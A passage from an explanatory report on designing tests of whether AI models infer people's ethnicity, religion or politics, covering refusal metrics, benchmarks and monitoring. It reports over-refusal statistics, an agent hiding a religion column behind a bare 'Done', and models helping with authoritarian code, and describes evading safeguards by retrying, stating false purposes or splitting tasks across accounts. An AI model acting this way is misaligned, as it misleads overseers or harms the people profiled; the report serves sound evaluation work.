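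Testers should send each prompt several times, because someone who wants a label can retry after a refusal. Datta and colleagues sent identical image requests five times and found that OpenAI's model sometimes refused and sometimes complied, while Google's was more consistent. A model that refuses 80% of the time, independently on each attempt, will comply at least once in five attempts 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵).

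Invented people are the safest subjects for most of the test. *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026), which tests whether models obey limits on how precisely they disclose personal details, uses only invented profiles. But invented people have no real ethnicity, religion or politics, so testers can't use them to measure how accurately a model infers these traits. To measure accuracy, testers need volunteers who have stated their own traits and agreed to take part.

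About half the prompts should be ones the policy says to answer, including difficult ones such as a blind user's question about what a woman in a photograph is wearing, a request to translate a poster for a Uyghur rights march, and a bank's request for an audit program. The testers should write down the right answer to each prompt before running the test. Where sensible people disagree, as they do about telling the neighbour "quite possibly", the testers should accept either answer and report the split separately.

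### When the inference is only one step

Some requests require an inference about ethnicity, religion or politics without mentioning it. A user might ask an agent to write to 200 tenants and add a Ramadan greeting for the ones who would appreciate it. To do this, the agent has to decide who is Muslim. It might reply only "Done", even though the spreadsheet it made has a new "religion" column. A grader therefore has to read the files and the agent's actions as well as the reply. If the agent wrote a program, the grader should run it on invented names and check the output.

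The tester also needs a comparison, like the replies that Huang and colleagues collected without the sensitive records. For the tenants, the comparison could be the same mailing with a neutral New Year greeting. If the religion column still appears, the agent is sorting people by religion when the task doesn't require it.

In March 2026, models were very poor at noticing what code was for. Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five leading models on 138 scenarios in which someone tries to gain undue power over others, such as by building a surveillance system. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request. But when asked for a routine change to existing code, all five models nearly always complied, even though the code plainly served an authoritarian project. In a rare exception, Opus 4.6 declined to improve a program for identifying political dissidents.

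Developers have since released newer models, so these results may no longer hold. They are still a good reason to include coding tasks in any test of attribute inference, because a model that refuses to label 10,000 names might fix a bug in the program that labels them.

### Why one score misleads

Suppose a test contains 100 prompts that the model should refuse and 100 that it should answer. Three very different models can all get 84% right:

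| | Correctly refused, out of 100 | Correctly answered, out of 100 | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 68 | 84% |
| Model B | 68 | 100 | 84% |
| Model C | 84 | 84 | 84% |

Model A never labels anyone it shouldn't, but it refuses 32 reasonable requests. Model B answers all of those requests, but it also complies with 32 that it should have refused. Both models score 84%. GPT-4o also scored 84% on questions about voices, but that score alone doesn't show which kinds of mistakes it made.

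The overall score also depends on the mix of prompts. If only 100 of 10,000 real requests should be refused, Model A needlessly refuses 3,168 of them and is right 68.3% of the time. Model B wrongly complies with 32 and is right 99.7% of the time. Model B's score is almost perfect even though one of its 32 mistakes could be a list of 10,000 members of a minority.

So a developer should report wrongful compliance and over-refusal separately:

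wrongful compliance = requests wrongly fulfilled / all requests the model should refuse

over-refusal = requests wrongly refused / all requests the model should answer

It should break the first figure down by the number of people affected, because a wrong answer about one neighbour shouldn't count the same as a wrongly completed list.

For hedged answers, the developer should measure calibration by comparing the stated chances with how often the model is right. Suppose it gives a 60% chance in 100 cases and is right in 58, then gives a 90% chance in another 100 and is right in 70. It is off by 2 percentage points in the first set and by 20 in the second, so its average calibration error is 11 points. As with accuracy, the sample has to resemble the population on which people will use the model. This measure applies only where the policy allows an estimate, such as in an audit or in answer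 to a user's question about his own politics, because good calibration doesn't justify a guess the model shouldn't have made.

The last measure is equal treatment, which testers can check by asking the same questions about different groups and comparing the refusal rates. This takes many prompts. If a model refuses 10 of 50 questions about Swedes and 15 of 50 about Pakistanis, the gap is 10 points with a standard error of nearly 9, so it could easily be chance. With 500 questions about each group, the standard error would fall below 3 points, and the same gap would be unlikely to be chance.

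A real gap between groups can also have an innocent cause. In the North Carolina test, Haiku gave no usable label for 75.0% of Black voters, 67.5% of White voters, 29.4% of Asian voters and 18.2% of Hispanic voters. Uncertainty about surnames that several groups share probably explains much of this difference. To find out whether safety training also contributes, a tester would have to compare equally informative names and count outright refusals separately from "Unknown" answers.

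### Published scores for over-refusal

OpenAI published a separate score for over-refusal in April 2025. On harmless prompts that touch on dangerous subjects, such as a request to translate "How do I build a bomb?" into Spanish, o3 correctly complied 84% of the time, o4-mini 81% and the older o1 86%. The prompts were general, so these scores don't measure how often o3 would refuse to explain a surname. o3's 84% also covers only requests the model should answer, while GPT-4o's 84% includes requests it should refuse.

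The same system card shows that a small gain in safety can come with many more needless refusals. For requests to generate images, OpenAI compared its safeguards when GPT-4o or o3 made the refusals. With o3, the share of results that weren't unsafe rose from 0.96 to 0.98, but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.86 to 0.55. OpenAI described the models as being "at parity", which is accurate only if needless refusals are ignored.

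More recent statements are less precise. In its September 2026 safety overview, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and makes fewer unnecessary refusals. Anthropic reports "very low rates of over-refusal" on prompts related to its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. If both companies are right, the 0.84 figure is out of date for current models. But a model can answer most harmless prompts and still refuse too often when a question mentions religion.

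Safety training can damage other abilities. Pathmanathan and Huang found that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost about half its performance on general tests after they trained it on the reasoning of a much smaller model. A developer that trains a model not to infer ethnicity should therefore test its general knowledge and mathematics, and check that it can still teach the history of the Druze, describe a photograph and write BISG code.

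### What existing benchmarks measure

Several recent tests cover part of the problem. *The Model Hears You* (2025) is the most direct test for voices. It gave OpenAI's GPT-4 ten recordings from each of seven ethnic groups and asked it to identify the speaker's ethnicity, for three stated reasons: to study the harm of stereotypes, to deal with a student accused of breaking a dress code, and to identify the defendant in a rape case. With ordinary prompts, GPT-4 refused every time, whatever the group or the reason. It treated the groups equally, but so would a model that refused every question about a recording. Asking about the speakers' accents as well would have revealed any difference between the two.

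The North Carolina study comes close to a refusal test for names, although its aim was to find good tools for research. Every request asked for a label, so the study can't show whether Haiku would refuse harmless questions about the same names. *PDC-Bench* uses a grading model to record when a reply infers someone's origin from their name, but these records don't affect the violation rates. A developer could turn them into a score with little extra work.

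Other benchmarks measure how well models infer traits if they answer. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) scored six models from 0 to 100 on 12 private attributes, first from text alone and then with pictures. Adding pictures raised the average score for sex from 18.5 to 92.9, while every model scored below 6 for income. A low score could mean that the model didn't know or that it wouldn't say. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on everyday videos, 76.9% of GPT-4o mini's guesses at people's occupations were right, but it guessed in only 3.5% of cases, so reporting its accuracy alone would exaggerate the threat to privacy.

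Surveillance benchmarks test how models respond to requests for harmful systems. In *SocialHarmBench* (2025), 16.8% of the prompts concern surveillance and monitoring. According to Hussain, it excludes requests that might be innocent so that the harmful intent is clear. This makes it easier to score whether a model wrongly complies, but the benchmark doesn't measure how often a model refuses legitimate requests.

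Hussain took the opposite approach and included requests that might be ordinary technical work, such as designing a face-recognition system with several cameras. Some asked for ways to infer politics or immigration status from people's data. In spring 2026, ChatGPT gave substantial help with 33 of 55 plainly worded requests, so a user often didn't need any tricks. Some of those 33 answers may have been fine, and 55 hand-picked prompts can't show how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general.

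A test that contains only harmful requests is easy to misread, because it cannot show whether a model also refuses requests it should answer. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 91% of requests in a later version of Hall's test and describes such models as "smart but paralyzed". Hall wrote these requests to find out whether a model would help a dictator, so refusing 91% of them is mostly success.

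A model that reliably refuses such requests is also harder to check for stereotypes. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids refusals by supplying a photograph as information about the user and asking for something unrelated to the person, such as a story or an explanation of a term. None of the tested models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused. If a model's stories vary with the ethnicity of the person in the photograph, it is still acting on an inference it would decline to state.

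### False purposes and divided tasks

A test can measure how a stated purpose changes the answer, but not whether real users are telling the truth about their purpose. Suppose a model labels names in 5% of cases when the user gives no reason and in 95% when the user adds "for a fairness audit". The test shows that anyone who adds the phrase will usually get the labels. A developer could train the model to ask for more detail, but a careful liar can supply that too. It is more useful to test whether the answer would be acceptable if the purpose were false. A finished column of labels fails this test, but a program that saves only totals passes fairly well.

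Users can also split a task into smaller requests. Someone with 10,000 names can paste 20 into each of 500 conversations. Or they can ask for a list of common Druze surnames one day, a program that matches two lists the next, and help with merging addresses a week later. Each request looks harmless, so every answer would pass a test in which answers are graded one by one.

Longer test conversations catch some of this. Anthropic runs multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance, and reports that Claude Sonnet 5 raises concerns earlier than previous models did about where a request is heading. Raising concerns earlier helps only when the user stays in one conversation.

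Only the developer can look across conversations and accounts, so it should test its monitoring along with the model. It could give a team of testers a list of invented names, ten accounts and a week, and ask them to get as many religious labels as they can. The test would measure how many labels they obtained and how long the developer took to notice. If the testers failed, that would be encouraging, but it would not prove that the safeguards work, because other people may think of better methods. OpenAI makes a similar point about its alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra, warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

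The developer should run the same exercise with honest users. A doctoral student auditing landlords might also send 500 batches of names from one account. If monitoring led to her account being closed in the first hour, that would be a mistake, and tests of the model's replies would not detect it.
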